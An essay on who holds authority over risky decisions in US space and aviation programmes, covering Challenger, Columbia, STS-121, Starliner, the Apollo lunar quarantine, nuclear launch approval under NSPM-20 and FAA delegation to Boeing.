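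So Thiokol had something close to a veto, but gave it up within the hour. Its staff left the call for what they said would be five minutes and stayed off for about thirty. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, a senior vice-president, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then made the decision, and Kilminster rejoined the call and recommended launching. The commission concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed its position, at Marshall's urging, "to accommodate a major customer".

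Lund's explanation was that the burden of proof had moved. Thiokol had always had to convince Marshall that its boosters were ready, but that night, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." The engineers could not do this. O-rings had also leaked on a flight at 75°F, and when someone asked Boisjoly to quantify the effect of cold, he could not. This mixed evidence could show neither that the joint would fail nor that it was safe, so the outcome depended on which the engineers had to prove.

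### Why Level I and Level II did not know

The officials with authority over the launch were not on the call.

| Official | Post | What he knew of Thiokol's advice before launch |
|---|---|---|
| Lawrence Mulloy and Stanley Reinartz | Project managers at Marshall | Heard the advice and its reversal on the call |
| William Lucas | Director of Marshall, outside the launch decision chain | Learned at about 5 a.m. that some at Thiokol had objected and that the matter was settled |
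| Arnold Aldrich | Programme manager (Level II) | Nothing |
| Jesse Moore | Associate Administrator (Level I) | Nothing |
| Gene Thomas | Launch director | Nothing |

Reinartz's deputy had suggested that evening that he alert Aldrich. Reinartz told the Rogers Commission that he himself decided not to. Towards midnight, he and Mulloy telephoned Aldrich to warn him that rough seas might prevent ships from recovering parts of the boosters after the flight, but they did not mention the O-rings.

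Mulloy argued that he had followed the rules. No launch criterion covered the temperature of the joints, so the launch needed no waiver. The contractor had recommended the launch in writing. Project managers settled many problems at their own level without telling Aldrich or Moore, and he considered this one of them. The argument deserves some weight, because senior reviewers cannot study every technical dispute. But it left the decision about whether to refer the dispute to the project managers, who had just spent two hours arguing for the launch. A rule that any contractor's advice against launching must go to Level I, even if the contractor later withdraws it, would have taken that decision away from them with little extra work.

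Referral had been failing for months before that night. In July 1985, after an O-ring failed on one flight, Marshall placed a formal constraint on later launches. Mulloy then waived it for six flights in a row, and neither Moore nor Aldrich knew the constraint existed. NASA required projects to report each in-flight anomaly to Aldrich's office, but Marshall did not class O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so it did not report it. The certificates and review papers for Challenger's last flight did not mention the O-rings.

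The commission thought it "highly unlikely" that the senior officials would have launched if they had known all the facts. Thomas testified that he would have waited for 53°F. That is easier to say after a disaster, and Lucas's conduct gives some reason to doubt the commission's view. Lucas knew that morning that some at Thiokol had first advised against launching below 53°F, but he had also seen Kilminster's signed recommendation to launch, and he raised no objection. Telling Moore only that Thiokol had raised a concern and resolved it might have had as little effect. Moore probably needed to hear from Boisjoly, or at least to learn that the engineers still disagreed.

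Rogers also complained that many people had avoided taking a position. He said the process should require people to take stands, and that "you should have a record of it," according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*. Twenty years later, when NASA's two most senior technical officials opposed a launch, the agency had a record of their positions.

### Safety staff who depended on the programme

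The Rogers Commission wanted a headquarters safety office with its own staff and direct authority across the agency. NASA created the office in July 1986 but did not give it that authority, and safety staff still relied on programmes and field centres for funding. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), government auditors found in 1990 that NASA still had no independent and effective safety organisation, and a review team found in 1999 that safety staff were not independent enough.

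By January 2003, shuttles had been returning for years with damage from insulating foam that broke off the external fuel tank. That month, foam hit Columbia's wing during launch. Engineers on a Debris Assessment Team wanted photographs of the damage while the shuttle was in orbit, but the programme's managers would not authorise them. The managers knew from launch film that this strike was unlike any seen before, but after 22 years of foam strikes they regarded the damage as a maintenance job for after landing. They had also assumed, without studying the question, that a damaged shuttle could not be saved. Columbia broke up as it re-entered the atmosphere.

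Safety staff should have challenged this, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that they had said little. Programmes bought safety services from the field centres, so a programme's budget affected how much checking it received. Safety specialists also owed their jobs to the managers they checked. One division chief at Johnson represented the centre, the shuttle programme and headquarters at different points in the safety process. Before each launch he organised a safety review for headquarters that included his own work. A safety officer who disagreed with the programme had to win the argument in a meeting where "the other side almost always has more information and analytic capability".

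The headquarters safety office signed the certificate for each flight, so it had formal authority, but it had no real authority. The board could not show that independent staff would have saved Columbia. They would have seen the same long series of safe landings and might have been just as reassured. But they would have had a better chance of getting the photographs, because they could have asked for them without depending on the programme for money or goodwill.

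The board's main concern was who controlled the shuttle's technical requirements. It recommended an independent technical authority that would own them and decide on every waiver. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," board member Stephen Turcotte told Graham Warwick of FlightGlobal. The board also wanted a separate safety organisation with line authority over safety staff at every level. But it warned that extra layers of protection make an organisation more complicated and can interact in unintended ways.

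### What the Navy's record can show

The board's main models came from the US Navy. SUBSAFE, a programme to prevent flooding in submarines and help them recover from it, began two months after the submarine Thresher sank in 1963. Until a submarine passed a new certification, the Navy limited its depth and manoeuvres. A programme manager who wants to depart from a SUBSAFE requirement needs approval from two other organisations, one with final authority over technical requirements and one that verifies compliance. The board found that the Navy granted few exceptions and that budget pressure had relatively little effect on the programme.

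Naval Reactors, which the Navy runs jointly with the Department of Energy, has a different structure. It is responsible for naval nuclear propulsion from research and design to disposal, while the fleet operates the ships within limits that it sets. Its director serves for at least eight years, and its leaders ask for minority opinions. If nobody disagrees with a proposal, managers must look for the objections themselves. The technical authority is itself responsible for safety, rather than leaving it only to a separate office of inspectors. Naval Reactors also designed the machinery it judges, so it largely avoids the usual objection that a review body knows less than the unit it reviews.

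By 2003 Naval Reactors had more than 5,500 reactor-years of operation without a reactor accident. That is an excellent record, although it is statistically consistent with a true accident rate as high as about one in 1,800 reactor-years. SUBSAFE's record is harder to interpret. The Navy lost a second nuclear submarine, Scorpion, in 1968, five years after the programme began, and the board named no later loss. If submarines had kept sinking at the 1960s rate of two a decade, the chance of losing none in the next 35 years would have been less than one in a thousand, so the underlying rate probably fell. But the 1960s may have been an unlucky decade. If the underlying rate was one loss every twenty years, the chance of losing none in those 35 years was about 17% without any improvement.

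Even a real improvement would not show that independent approval caused it. The Navy also tightened its technical requirements and trained its people on the Thresher and Scorpion accidents, and newer submarines replaced older ones. The Navy had no fleet without SUBSAFE for comparison. Scorpion is hard to count either way, because nobody knows for certain what sank it.

The board's third model was the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit research centre that independently checks Air Force rockets from design to launch and sends the Air Force a letter stating that each vehicle is ready. The board reported a failure rate of 2.9% for launches under this system, against 14.6% for commercial ones, and gave Aerospace much of the credit. But the Air Force may also have bought better-proven rockets and paid for more testing, which could explain part of the gap.

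### The technical authorities that NASA built

After the Columbia accident, NASA made its chief engineer the agency's technical authority, and later gave parallel roles to the heads of safety and of health. Engineers and safety specialists now work alongside each programme on their behalf, but the programme doesn't fund them. If they and a programme manager disagree about a requirement or a risk, either side can take the dispute to more senior officials.

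This corrected the dependence on programme money that the board had criticised. But the Administrator still delegates the technical authorities their power and decides any dispute that goes high enough. The director of Naval Reactors also has a long fixed term, which makes it easier to refuse a superior.

### Two "no-go" votes on Discovery

Michael Griffin, the Administrator from 2005, used that final authority on the shuttle flight STS-121. The external tank's pressure and power lines ran through 37 brackets covered in foam. These foam coverings, called ice-frost ramps, could also break off. Engineers were divided over whether to redesign the ramps before flying again. SpaceNews reported that Griffin decided in April 2006 to fly with the old ones and to look for a better design to introduce within several flights.

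At the Flight Readiness Review that June, NASA's chief engineer, Chris Scolese, and its safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, both voted "no-go". Griffin overruled them and cleared the shuttle Discovery for launch on 1 July. Spaceflight Now's *Shuttle launch date set despite safety objections* (2006) reported that NASA had formally rated the danger from the ramps "probable/catastrophic". Harwood's *Officials tell reporters about 'no-go' shuttle launch votes* (2006) reported that no shuttle had flown before with a system in the "unacceptable risk" category.

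NASASpaceflight's *Dissent against STS-121 launch was widespread* (2006) quoted propulsion engineers further down the agency, at the Johnson, Kennedy and Marshall centres, who also called the risk unacceptable. They wrote that a catastrophe "could easily happen in the life of the program". That claim covers many flights, so the chance on any single flight could still have been small.

Griffin accepted that foam might damage the shuttle but denied that this would kill anyone. "I do not see this as being a crew loss situation," he said in *NASA Chief Michael Griffin's STS-121 Flight Rationale Explained*. He reasoned that the crew would still reach orbit and could then repair the damage or wait in the International Space Station for a rescue shuttle. He also had a reason not to delay the launch, because a successful flight would allow NASA to resume building the station later that year.

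The two dissenters, O'Connor and Scolese, wrote in *NASA Statement on Decision to Launch Shuttle Discovery* (2006) that NASA should redesign the ramps before flying, but they agreed with Griffin that the crew could return safely. Harwood's *Opposition to flight hinges on risk to shuttle, not crew* (2006) describes handwritten notes they added to the flight certificate, which said that they did not oppose Griffin's decision. In the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Officials Explain Dissent Over Shuttle Launch*, O'Connor said he considered the risk of losing the vehicle unacceptable but the risk of losing the crew acceptable.

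The safety chief's position was coherent, even though a "no-go" without an objection to launching sounds like one of Rogers's "maybes". He judged the danger to people and left the Administrator to decide whether to risk an expensive spacecraft and perhaps the rest of the programme. Unlike Moore in 1986, Griffin knew who disagreed with him and why, and he defended his choice in public before the launch.

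His argument was weak in one respect, because a rescue shuttle would presumably have needed a tank with the same ramps, so the danger that stranded the first crew would also have threatened the second. Under the Columbia board's design, the technical authority would have decided whether to waive the requirement. Given their notes, O'Connor and Scolese might have granted the waiver, but Griffin would have had to ask for it.

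### What a safe flight proves

Discovery launched on 4 July 2006 and returned safely, but one safe flight is almost no evidence that Griffin was right. Suppose, for illustration, that the dissenters thought the ramps had a 1 in 50 chance of destroying the shuttle, and that Griffin thought it was 1 in 500. The probability of a safe flight would be 98% on the dissenters' estimate and 99.8% on Griffin's. Someone who began by thinking the two estimates equally likely should afterwards give the dissenters' figure a probability of 49.5% instead of 50%. The odds would reach ten to one in Griffin's favour only after about 127 safe flights with the same ramps, nearly as many as the shuttle made in its whole history.

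Losing the shuttle would have been stronger evidence than a safe flight, because a loss was ten times as likely on the dissenters' estimate as on Griffin's. But it would not have proved Griffin wrong either, since a sensible gamble can still fail. The dispute was also partly about how much risk to a spacecraft was worth taking to finish a space station, which no flight could have settled.

NASA had gone wrong before by judging its decisions in this way. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) recounts that the sociologist Diane Vaughan called this "the normalization of deviance", in which people gradually redefine an anomaly as normal. Each shuttle that landed safely with eroded O-rings or foam damage made the next flight look more acceptable, although the fault was still there. On the eve of Challenger's launch, Mulloy cited 24 successful flights as a reason not to impose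 a new temperature limit.

It is fairer to judge a decision by what the decision-maker knew and could have found out at the time, and Griffin does reasonably well by that standard. Near misses also help in judging decisions, because they show how much margin remained when nothing went wrong. NASA had several with its next crewed spacecraft.

### Starliner's launch and its empty return

In 2014 NASA awarded fixed-price contracts worth $4.2 billion to Boeing and $2.6 billion to SpaceX to carry astronauts to the space station. It wanted two different vehicles so it would still have one if the other failed. SpaceX's Crew Dragon first carried a crew in 2020. Boeing's capsule, Starliner, had thruster failures on uncrewed test flights in 2019 and 2022. The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026) describes NASA's investigation report on the crewed flight that followed. Even before the 2019 flight,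 tests had shown that the thrusters might get hotter than their qualification limits allowed. NASA still accepted the risk for a crewed flight without resolving the problem, and so misjudged how serious it was.

Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams launched in Starliner on 5 June 2024. As they approached the station, five thrusters failed, and the capsule could no longer move forward or fully control its direction. Controllers recovered four of the thrusters, and the crew docked. The mission was planned for eight to 14 days, but a long argument followed about whether the astronauts should go home in the same capsule.

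Boeing said publicly in early August that it remained confident Starliner could bring its crew back. NASA had flight data and the results of ground tests at White Sands in New Mexico, but it had not established why the thrusters had failed and so could not reliably predict how they would behave. On 24 August, after an agency-level review, Administrator Bill Nelson announced that Starliner would return empty. Central Florida Public Media's *NASA chief blames Boeing, agency for failed Starliner astronaut mission* (2026) credits the decision to NASA and Boeing together, but according to NASA's own account, NASA made the decision, which fits better with Boeing's statements that month.

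Starliner landed safely in September, but it was a near miss. A thruster on the crew module failed during the descent, leaving only one to control movement about that axis. If that one had failed too, the investigators wrote, it "would have resulted in a loss of crew". Had the astronauts been aboard, they would probably have survived, and Boeing could have said it had been right. Even so, the near miss supports NASA's caution more than the safe landing counts against it.

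NASA could also refuse more easily than an agency with only one spacecraft, because Wilmore and Williams could stay on the station and come home in a Crew Dragon, as they did in March 2025. The long wait was a modest loss compared with two deaths, so even a small probability of disaster justified leaving the capsule empty.

### What the investigation found about authority

NASA reached the right decision through a poor process. It set up an independent investigation in February 2025 and published the report, of more than 300 pages, on 19 February 2026. The investigators named three root causes: NASA had been too hands-off early in the programme to learn enough about the spacecraft, Boeing's systems engineering had been inadequate, and the wish to keep two providers had led the commercial crew programme to accept more risk.

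The Space Review reports that some people in the 66 interviews felt NASA had to prove the capsule unsafe, when Boeing should have had to prove it safe. Lund described the same reversal in 1986. Others thought that strong personalities in the programme and at Boeing were lobbying. One said that disagreeing felt like "pushing a rock uphill". The management team published no agendas, so people went to every meeting in case it was the one that decided how the crew would return. Deadlines had already worn people down before the launch, as the programme had spent 41 months of the previous five years within six months of a scheduled launch date.

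Jared Isaacman, who became Administrator in December 2025, said that the most troubling failure was in decision-making and leadership, not hardware. Witnesses believed that managers in the commercial crew programme could succeed only if Starliner flew. Isaacman blamed Nelson for not getting directly involved in the dispute over the crew's return. He may not be impartial, because he was criticising a predecessor from another administration and has flown twice on SpaceX's Crew Dragon. But the investigators had finished their report before he took office, and he said that much of the responsibility was NASA's because it had accepted the vehicle and launched the crew.

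He also said NASA had lacked the knowledge to certify the capsule with confidence, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026). The agency relied on Boeing for much of what it knew, as does the aviation regulator, which lets Boeing's employees certify parts of the company's aircraft. NASA's technical authorities were independent of the programme by then, but they could not make up for information the agency had never collected.

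It was also unclear who was in charge. NASA has now classed the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, which covers damage of more than $2 million or an unexpected loss of control. It did not do so during the mission. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which Congress created after the fatal Apollo 1 fire of 1967, concluded that this omission helped to prolong a period in which, in the words of its member Charlie Precourt, "risk ownership and the decision-making authority were unclear" (Gizmodo, *Safety Panel Calls NASA Out for Downplaying the Boeing Starliner Mess*). Precourt said that declaring a mishap after docking would have made it much clearer who would decide about the crew's return.

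The panel feared that, without clear roles, choices about risk could pass to contractors whose interests differ from NASA's. It had asked NASA about this before Starliner launched. According to The Spokesman-Review, NASA assured the panel that everyone understood who had authority over the risks.

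## Lunar quarantine and nuclear launches: agencies that put outsiders at risk

Astronauts volunteer for their missions and usually know the dangers better than anyone, but NASA has also had to decide about risks to people who never volunteered. In 1969 it brought home three astronauts who, as far as anyone then knew, might have been carrying microbes from the Moon. It has also launched spacecraft containing plutonium, which an accident could scatter. Most of the people at risk had little to gain from either kind of mission. Other government agencies were responsible for protecting them, and NASA had to give those agencies some part in its decisions.

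### Why NASA accepted a quarantine

The Space Science Board, a committee of the National Academy of Sciences, warned in 1962 that bringing destructive organisms to Earth "could be a disaster of enormous significance to mankind", according to Prologue Magazine. Scientists generally believed the Moon was sterile, but nobody could prove it. The Manned Spacecraft Center in Houston, the operating unit for the Apollo missions, was trying to land a man on the Moon before the end of the decade and worried that strict quarantine rules would interfere.

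No law gave NASA the job of keeping lunar organisms out, but the Public Health Service could stop communicable diseases from entering the United States, and the Department of Agriculture controlled imports of soil and organisms. *When Biospheres Collide* (Meltzer, 2011) describes a meeting in September 1965 at which participants discussed whether the Public Health Service would let the Apollo crews into the country if NASA handled them as it had handled the Gemini crews, who had only orbited the Earth. The service's officials "emphatically replied that they would refuse such entry". James Goddard, who ran its Communicable Disease Center, wanted an effective quarantine even if it cost $50 million.

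Few reviewers have had as much leverage as the health officials. NASA could send a crew to the Moon without their consent, but it had to bring the crew home to a country that those officials might close to them. NASA's Houston center had no data to justify weaker precautions, so it planned a much larger laboratory than it had wanted, with living quarters where astronauts and staff could be isolated for at least three weeks. The October 1965 plan estimated the cost at $9.1 million for the building and about $7 million for its equipment. NASA also needed the health officials' support to persuade Congress to pay for the laboratory.

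### The agreement of 1967

NASA began setting up the Interagency Committee on Back Contamination in January 1966. "Back contamination" meant carrying organisms from space to Earth. David Sencer, who had succeeded Goddard at the Communicable Disease Center, chaired the committee. The agencies put the arrangement into a formal agreement in August 1967.

*Organizational Strategies for Protection Against Back Contamination* (Michaelsen and Mahoney, 1976) examined that agreement for NASA when the agency was considering bringing samples back from Mars. The agreement gave the committee eleven members: six from NASA, two from the Public Health Service, and one each from the Department of Agriculture, the Department of the Interior and the National Academy of Sciences. The chairman and his deputy came from the Public Health Service, but the committee could not meet unless someone from NASA attended.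 The committee could advise, recommend, consider and review. It had no money of its own, and the members from other agencies had full-time jobs elsewhere.

*Restricted by Whom?* (Pugel, 2017), a historical review by a NASA scientist, refers to voting members from the other agencies but notes that the agreement specified no voting procedure, so it is unclear what a vote would have decided. NASA regarded the committee as advisory, which frustrated some members.

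Michaelsen and Mahoney concluded that NASA had created the committee "as a means of fending off pressures from the concerned agencies". That harsh reading rests largely on how the committee was set up. A committee without a veto could still matter if its members' agencies had their own vetoes, but those powers were uncertain. NASA published its quarantine regulations on 16 July 1969, the day Apollo 11 launched, and Robinson (1970), in *Contamination of Earth's Ecosystem by Extraterrestrial Matter*, a doctoral dissertation in law, argued that they lacked sufficient legal authority. Michaelsen and Mahoney thought that whatever power existed belonged to the health, agriculture and interior departments. Nobody tested who had the authority, and NASA had good reason to avoid a test while three famous astronauts were waiting on a ship.

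The committee had more influence over what happened after the samples reached Houston. In theory, every regulatory agency would have had to approve their release to scientists. Apollo Explorer's *Where No Man Has Gone Before*, a NASA history, recounts that in January 1967 Sencer and George Low, Houston's deputy director, agreed on a quicker process. The committee would write the quarantine procedures, its representative would certify that Houston had followed them, and Houston's director, Robert Gilruth, would end the quarantine. If test results were doubtful, the laboratory could keep the samples until all the agencies concerned were satisfied. This was a sensible way to delegate authority, because outsiders set the standard in advance and Gilruth had discretion only when the results were clear.

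### The capsule at sea

The quarantine had a gap while the astronauts were being moved from the ocean to the recovery ship. Once aboard, they would enter a sealed trailer for the journey to Houston. The best way to contain any microbes until then was to lift the closed capsule onto the deck and connect it to the trailer with a plastic tunnel. Recovery managers refused to do this because the crew could be hurt if the capsule fell. They preferred to open the hatch at sea and throw in plastic suits with respirators, which the astronauts would put on before climbing into a raft.

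The committee then asked for a filter on the valve that ventilated the floating capsule. Houston replied that a filter would leave the crew with too little fresh air, and that fitting one in a rough sea would endanger the recovery team. They argued about this from 1966 until the spring of 1969. In March of that year, after reviewing a simulation that included parts of the recovery, the committee concluded that the procedures still allowed a breach.

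Sencer wrote to NASA's Administrator, Thomas Paine, on 7 April. According to Apollo Explorer, he pointed out that if organisms could escape at sea, the rest of the expensive quarantine was useless. The committee had considered recommending a delay to the first landing, but decided instead to ask for a filter on every later mission, and on the first only if fitting one would not delay the launch.

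So the committee gave up its main demand before Paine had to refuse it. But within days of the letter, NASA headquarters had ordered Houston to act on the committee's concerns, and Low had his staff reconsider both the filter and lifting the closed capsule. Houston rejected both again, but offered to reduce how much lunar dust reached the capsule. The astronauts would vacuum their suits in the lunar module, and air would flow from the capsule into the module while they moved between the two. Engineers also believed that the capsule's air system would filter out microbes during the 63-hour journey home.

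On 2 May the committee found this plan generally acceptable for the first mission, but wanted more test results and still wanted a filter from the second mission onwards. It certified the Houston laboratory on 5 June, six weeks before launch. The committee represented the public's interests and accepted the opening of the capsule at sea, so NASA did not overrule anyone.

The committee's reasoning is hard to defend. People knew least about lunar organisms before the first landing, so the first mission most needed a filter. A filter on Apollo 12 could not have contained a microbe that Apollo 11 had already released. The committee's position makes more sense as a response to the schedule. It had raised the problem more than two years earlier, but Houston treated the matter as settled, and by April 1969 a firm demand would have meant postponing the Moon landing. Unlike the committee, Aghion and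 Tirole's thesis jury has the excuse that it is not consulted until the document is finished.

### Would the quarantine have worked?

Apollo 11 vented cabin air during its descent to protect the crew from carbon dioxide poisoning, according to *The Apollo moon landing was real, but NASA's quarantine procedure was not*. The recovery team then opened the hatch while the capsule floated in the Pacific. The historian Degroot (2023), quoted by CTV News, concluded that if the crew had brought back microorganisms, "they would likely have escaped". John Rummel, a former NASA planetary protection officer, thought that organisms able to reproduce in the ocean would have doomed everyone (IFLScience's *After returning from the Moon, the Apollo 11 crew quarantined*).

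Scoles (2023) reports in *Cosmic luck*, drawing on Degroot's research, that inspections and tests found glove boxes and sterilising equipment in the laboratory that cracked, leaked or flooded. In the weeks after the crew returned, 24 workers were exposed to lunar material and had to go into quarantine. Plans for a fire or a medical emergency also involved breaking isolation.

Michaelsen and Mahoney reported in 1976 that people generally thought the quarantine would have failed against a living organism. Degroot's research adds detail about the laboratory and evidence that NASA knew of the weaknesses while telling the public it could protect the planet. Fast Company Middle East reported that he wrote that NASA could put "high-probability risks to individual astronauts and machines" ahead of unlikely risks to society.

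The planners had written down a version of this priority. One of the working assumptions listed by Pugel was that preserving human life should take precedence over maintaining quarantine. But the quarantine also existed to preserve human life, so the rule favoured the lives of three identifiable astronauts over those of a much larger number of people, who would be in danger only if the crew had brought back a harmful organism, which was very unlikely.

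Suppose, for illustration, that lifting the closed capsule had a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing all three astronauts, or 0.003 expected deaths. Suppose also that a dangerous lunar microbe would have killed 100 million people, and that lifting the capsule would have prevented this. Lifting it would then save more lives on average than it cost if the chance of such a microbe was above about 1 in 33 billion. But some people doubted that any quarantine could hold for long. According to Deccan Herald's *Cosmic luck*, the best anyone could do was slow the microbes' release until scientists found a countermeasure. If lifting the capsule had only a 1% chance of preventing the disaster, the break-even chance would rise to about 1 in 330 million.

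Someone nearly certain that the Moon was sterile could reasonably think the true chance was lower than either figure. NASA's choice may therefore have been right, but calling the danger remote was not enough to justify it. NASA needed to explain to people who could disagree how remote it thought the danger was, and why.

Outside advisers had more success in prolonging the quarantine than in tightening it. Early in 1970, after two landings, Sencer's committee recommended that NASA stop isolating crews. The Space Science Board reviewed the policy in February and, in Pugel's account, found no reason to discontinue it. NASA quarantined the Apollo 14 crew in 1971 and ended the practice that May. By then there was much better evidence that the Moon was sterile than when the committee gave way over the filter, so the advisers prevailed when a precaution was less likely to be useful.

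### Nuclear launches and the White House

In the 1960s, a single presidential procedure covered both lunar samples and nuclear launches. A 1963 memorandum from President Kennedy required agency heads to seek the President's approval, through his science adviser, for experiments that might harm the environment. Pugel lists the Apollo missions and the launch of nuclear power sources among NASA's uses of the procedure.

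President Carter's directive PD/NSC-25 set out a similar procedure on 14 December 1977 (FAS, *Presidential Directives*). According to Pugel, an agency had to refer any experiment that people might think could do major or lasting damage, even when its own staff were sure the fears were groundless. This is an unusually good referral rule because an agency cannot keep a case to itself just because it is sure the work is safe. NASA's booster managers kept the O-ring problem to themselves for that reason before Challenger's last flight.

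The directive set a separate process for nuclear launches. NASA convened an Interagency Nuclear Safety Review Panel that included the Defense and Energy departments. The Environmental Protection Agency and the National Academy of Sciences took part when needed. The panel examined the hazards and wrote a Safety Evaluation Report, which went to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). The agency head asked for the President's approval through OSTP. A week before the directive appeared, the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, had urged the White House to include the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in these reviews, and OSTP agreed the following month (NRC).

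Pugel names three missions that went through this process: Galileo to Jupiter, Cassini to Saturn and the Mars Science Laboratory, which carried the Curiosity rover. All three flew, but judging the panel's influence would require comparing the early safety analyses with the final designs.

### How NSPM-20 divides the decision

President Trump changed the process on 20 August 2019 with a memorandum, *Launch of Spacecraft Containing Space Nuclear Systems* (NSPM-20). It sorts launches into three tiers and sends only those in the highest tier to the White House.

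The tiers depend partly on the "A2 value", which international transport rules set for each radioactive substance to limit how much may travel in an ordinary package. They also depend on the dose, in rem, that an accident could give any one member of the public. For comparison, US radiation workers may receive up to 5 rem a year.

| Tier | Government launches it covers | Who authorises them | Review by an interagency board |
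|---|---|---|---|
| I | Radioactive material up to 100,000 times the A2 value | Head of the sponsoring agency | No |
| II | More than 100,000 times the A2 value; or at least a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of a 5 to 25 rem exposure; or a reactor using low-enriched uranium | Head of the sponsoring agency | Yes |
| III | At least a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of an exposure above 25 rem; or a reactor using any other nuclear fuel | The President, or in many cases the director of OSTP | Yes |

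Low-enriched uranium contains less than 20% uranium-235. Launches of reactors that use any other fuel fall under Tier III because the fuel could contribute to the spread of nuclear weapons. The director of OSTP may authorise a Tier III launch without referring it to the President, unless the sponsor is the Defense Department or an intelligence agency. Those requests go to the President through the national security adviser.

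The memorandum gives no figures for how long the old process took or what it cost. But it lets agencies reuse an earlier safety analysis of the same power system, and brings reviewers in soon after the first design to avoid "unnecessary delays in the launch timeline". The White House evidently thought reviews could be repetitive and slow.

Suppose NASA wanted to repeat the Mars Science Laboratory mission with enough plutonium to exceed the Tier I limit. Under PD/NSC-25, NASA would convene the safety panel and then ask the White House for approval. Under NSPM-20, NASA must first have a Safety Analysis Report prepared. If the report estimates a 1 in 500,000 chance that someone receives between 5 and 25 rem, and a 1 in 2 million chance that someone receives more than 25 rem, the launch falls in Tier II, and NASA's Administrator can authorise it after considering the board's review.

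If the analysts later doubled the second estimate to 1 in a million, the launch would move to Tier III and the decision would go to the White House. With either estimate, the launch would still meet the memorandum's safety guidelines, which allow a 1 in 100,000 chance of an exposure above 25 rem. There have been far too few launches to show whether the true chance is 1 in a million or half that, so the figure has to come from accident models. The sponsoring agency is responsible for having these made and pays for the work, even if the Department of Energy does it.

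NSPM-20 therefore leaves NASA with considerable influence over referral. The limit on radioactive material is harder to manipulate, since anyone who knows what is on board can calculate whether a launch exceeds it. But exceeding it only puts the launch in Tier II. An estimated probability determines whether a plutonium-powered mission needs consent from anyone outside the agency.

The dose threshold also does not account for how many people an accident would affect. An accident that gave a million people 4 rem each would not put a launch in Tier III, whereas one that gave a single person 26 rem could. The safety report must include an estimate of how many people might receive more than 5 rem, so the Administrator would see some of this information, but it does not affect who makes the decision.

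### The new safety board

NSPM-20 replaced the old panel with an Interagency Nuclear Safety Review Board. Its members come from the State, Defense, Energy and Transportation departments, the Environmental Protection Agency and NASA, with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission joining as appropriate. The board has a wider membership than the old panel's core, and it starts work early enough for engineers to act on its advice. Sencer's committee would have benefited if its objections had been resolved while the Apollo capsule was still easy to change.

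The board judges the quality of the safety analysis and looks for gaps, but it is not responsible for repeating the analysis or doing its own. This saves time and money, but a reviewer who doubts the 1 in 2 million estimate has no second estimate to compare it with, though they can ask for more work.

When another agency sponsors a launch, its head asks NASA's Administrator for the review, and the two agree on terms and cost. When NASA is the sponsor, the Administrator fills both roles. He then receives the board's report and, for Tier II launches, decides whether to proceed. An honest Administrator may handle this well, but the procedure gives outsiders little reason to assume that he will.

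### Should an agency judge the risk it creates?

One argument for NSPM-20 is that sending fewer launches to the White House could let it examine the dangerous ones properly. White House officials cannot study every small radioactive heater that keeps an instrument warm, and in Aghion and Tirole's model an overloaded superior ends up approving whatever subordinates propose. Delegation also makes one person answerable. A later White House directive, reproduced by CustomsMobile, gives the sponsoring agency "primary responsibility for safety" in government programmes of this kind, and it is reasonable for the official with that responsibility to authorise the launch.

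Kelvin Droegemeier, then director of OSTP, said the memorandum's main aim was to ensure "rigorous and effective" safety reviews before any nuclear launch, ExecutiveGov reported. But the memorandum also requires agencies to ensure that the safe use of nuclear systems remains "a viable option" for space missions. An Administrator deciding on a Tier II launch must therefore protect the public and keep the technology viable, and the agency's own mission depends on the decision.

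In 1970, Robinson made the legal version of this objection about lunar samples. He complained of "acceptable scientific risk which is thrust upon the public" without effective participation by the people exposed, at home or abroad. He wanted Congress to pass a law giving agencies clear authority over quarantine and bringing foreign experts into the process. He also explored whether citizens could ask a court to stop a mission, which would force judges to examine the rules and how NASA had made them.

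NSPM-20 creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a person living near the launch site could not sue NASA under it for putting a mission in the wrong tier. They could sue under federal environmental law, which still applies to every launch. But courts would have trouble with the technical questions, and a lawsuit filed close to launch could seriously harm a planetary mission with a short launch window.

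Moving every nuclear launch decision back to the White House would only partly meet Robinson's objection, since the President also gains from a successful mission. The interagency board could instead decide each launch's tier and commission its own estimate when the sponsor's figure is close to the threshold, a smaller change that would address more of the problem. NASA would still authorise most launches but would no longer control the estimate that determines whether it can.

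NSPM-20 already prevents private companies from authorising their own launches. A company that wants to launch a nuclear system needs a licence from the Secretary of Transportation in all three tiers, and the Secretary may ask the board to review the company's analysis. If NASA launches the same system in Tier II, its own Administrator can approve the launch, although the people under the flight path face the same danger.

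## Aircraft certification: Boeing employees signing for the regulator

The US Transportation Department, which licenses private nuclear launches, lets aircraft manufacturers approve much of their own work. Its Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify every US-built aircraft before it can be sold and used in the country. Under the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) programme, a manufacturer's own employees make many of the findings needed for certification and sign some of the certificates on the FAA's behalf. Boeing's 737 MAX went through this process. Two crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board.

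### How the delegation works

US law allows the FAA to let qualified private people issue certificates and carry out the related tests and inspections, according to the FAA's *Delegated Organizations*. The agency has done this for more than 50 years. The FAA's *Establishment of Organization Designation Authorization Program* (2005) set up the present system, which opened delegation to more organisations and gave them more tasks.

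The company creates a unit of its own staff, who check designs and test results against the FAA's rules. For a type certificate, which approves an aircraft's design, the unit sends its conclusions to the FAA. *Organization Designation Authorization*, by the law firm Adams and Reese, explains that the FAA reviews these conclusions and issues the certificate only if it agrees. The FAA therefore still decides whether to approve the design as a whole, but it may delegate most of the findings behind that decision.

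The FAA chooses which items to delegate to companies and which to retain. It intended to delegate well-understood, low-risk items so that its own staff could concentrate on new or safety-critical ones. On the 737 MAX, it delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks (32%) in 2013 and 79 of 91 (87%) by November 2016, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

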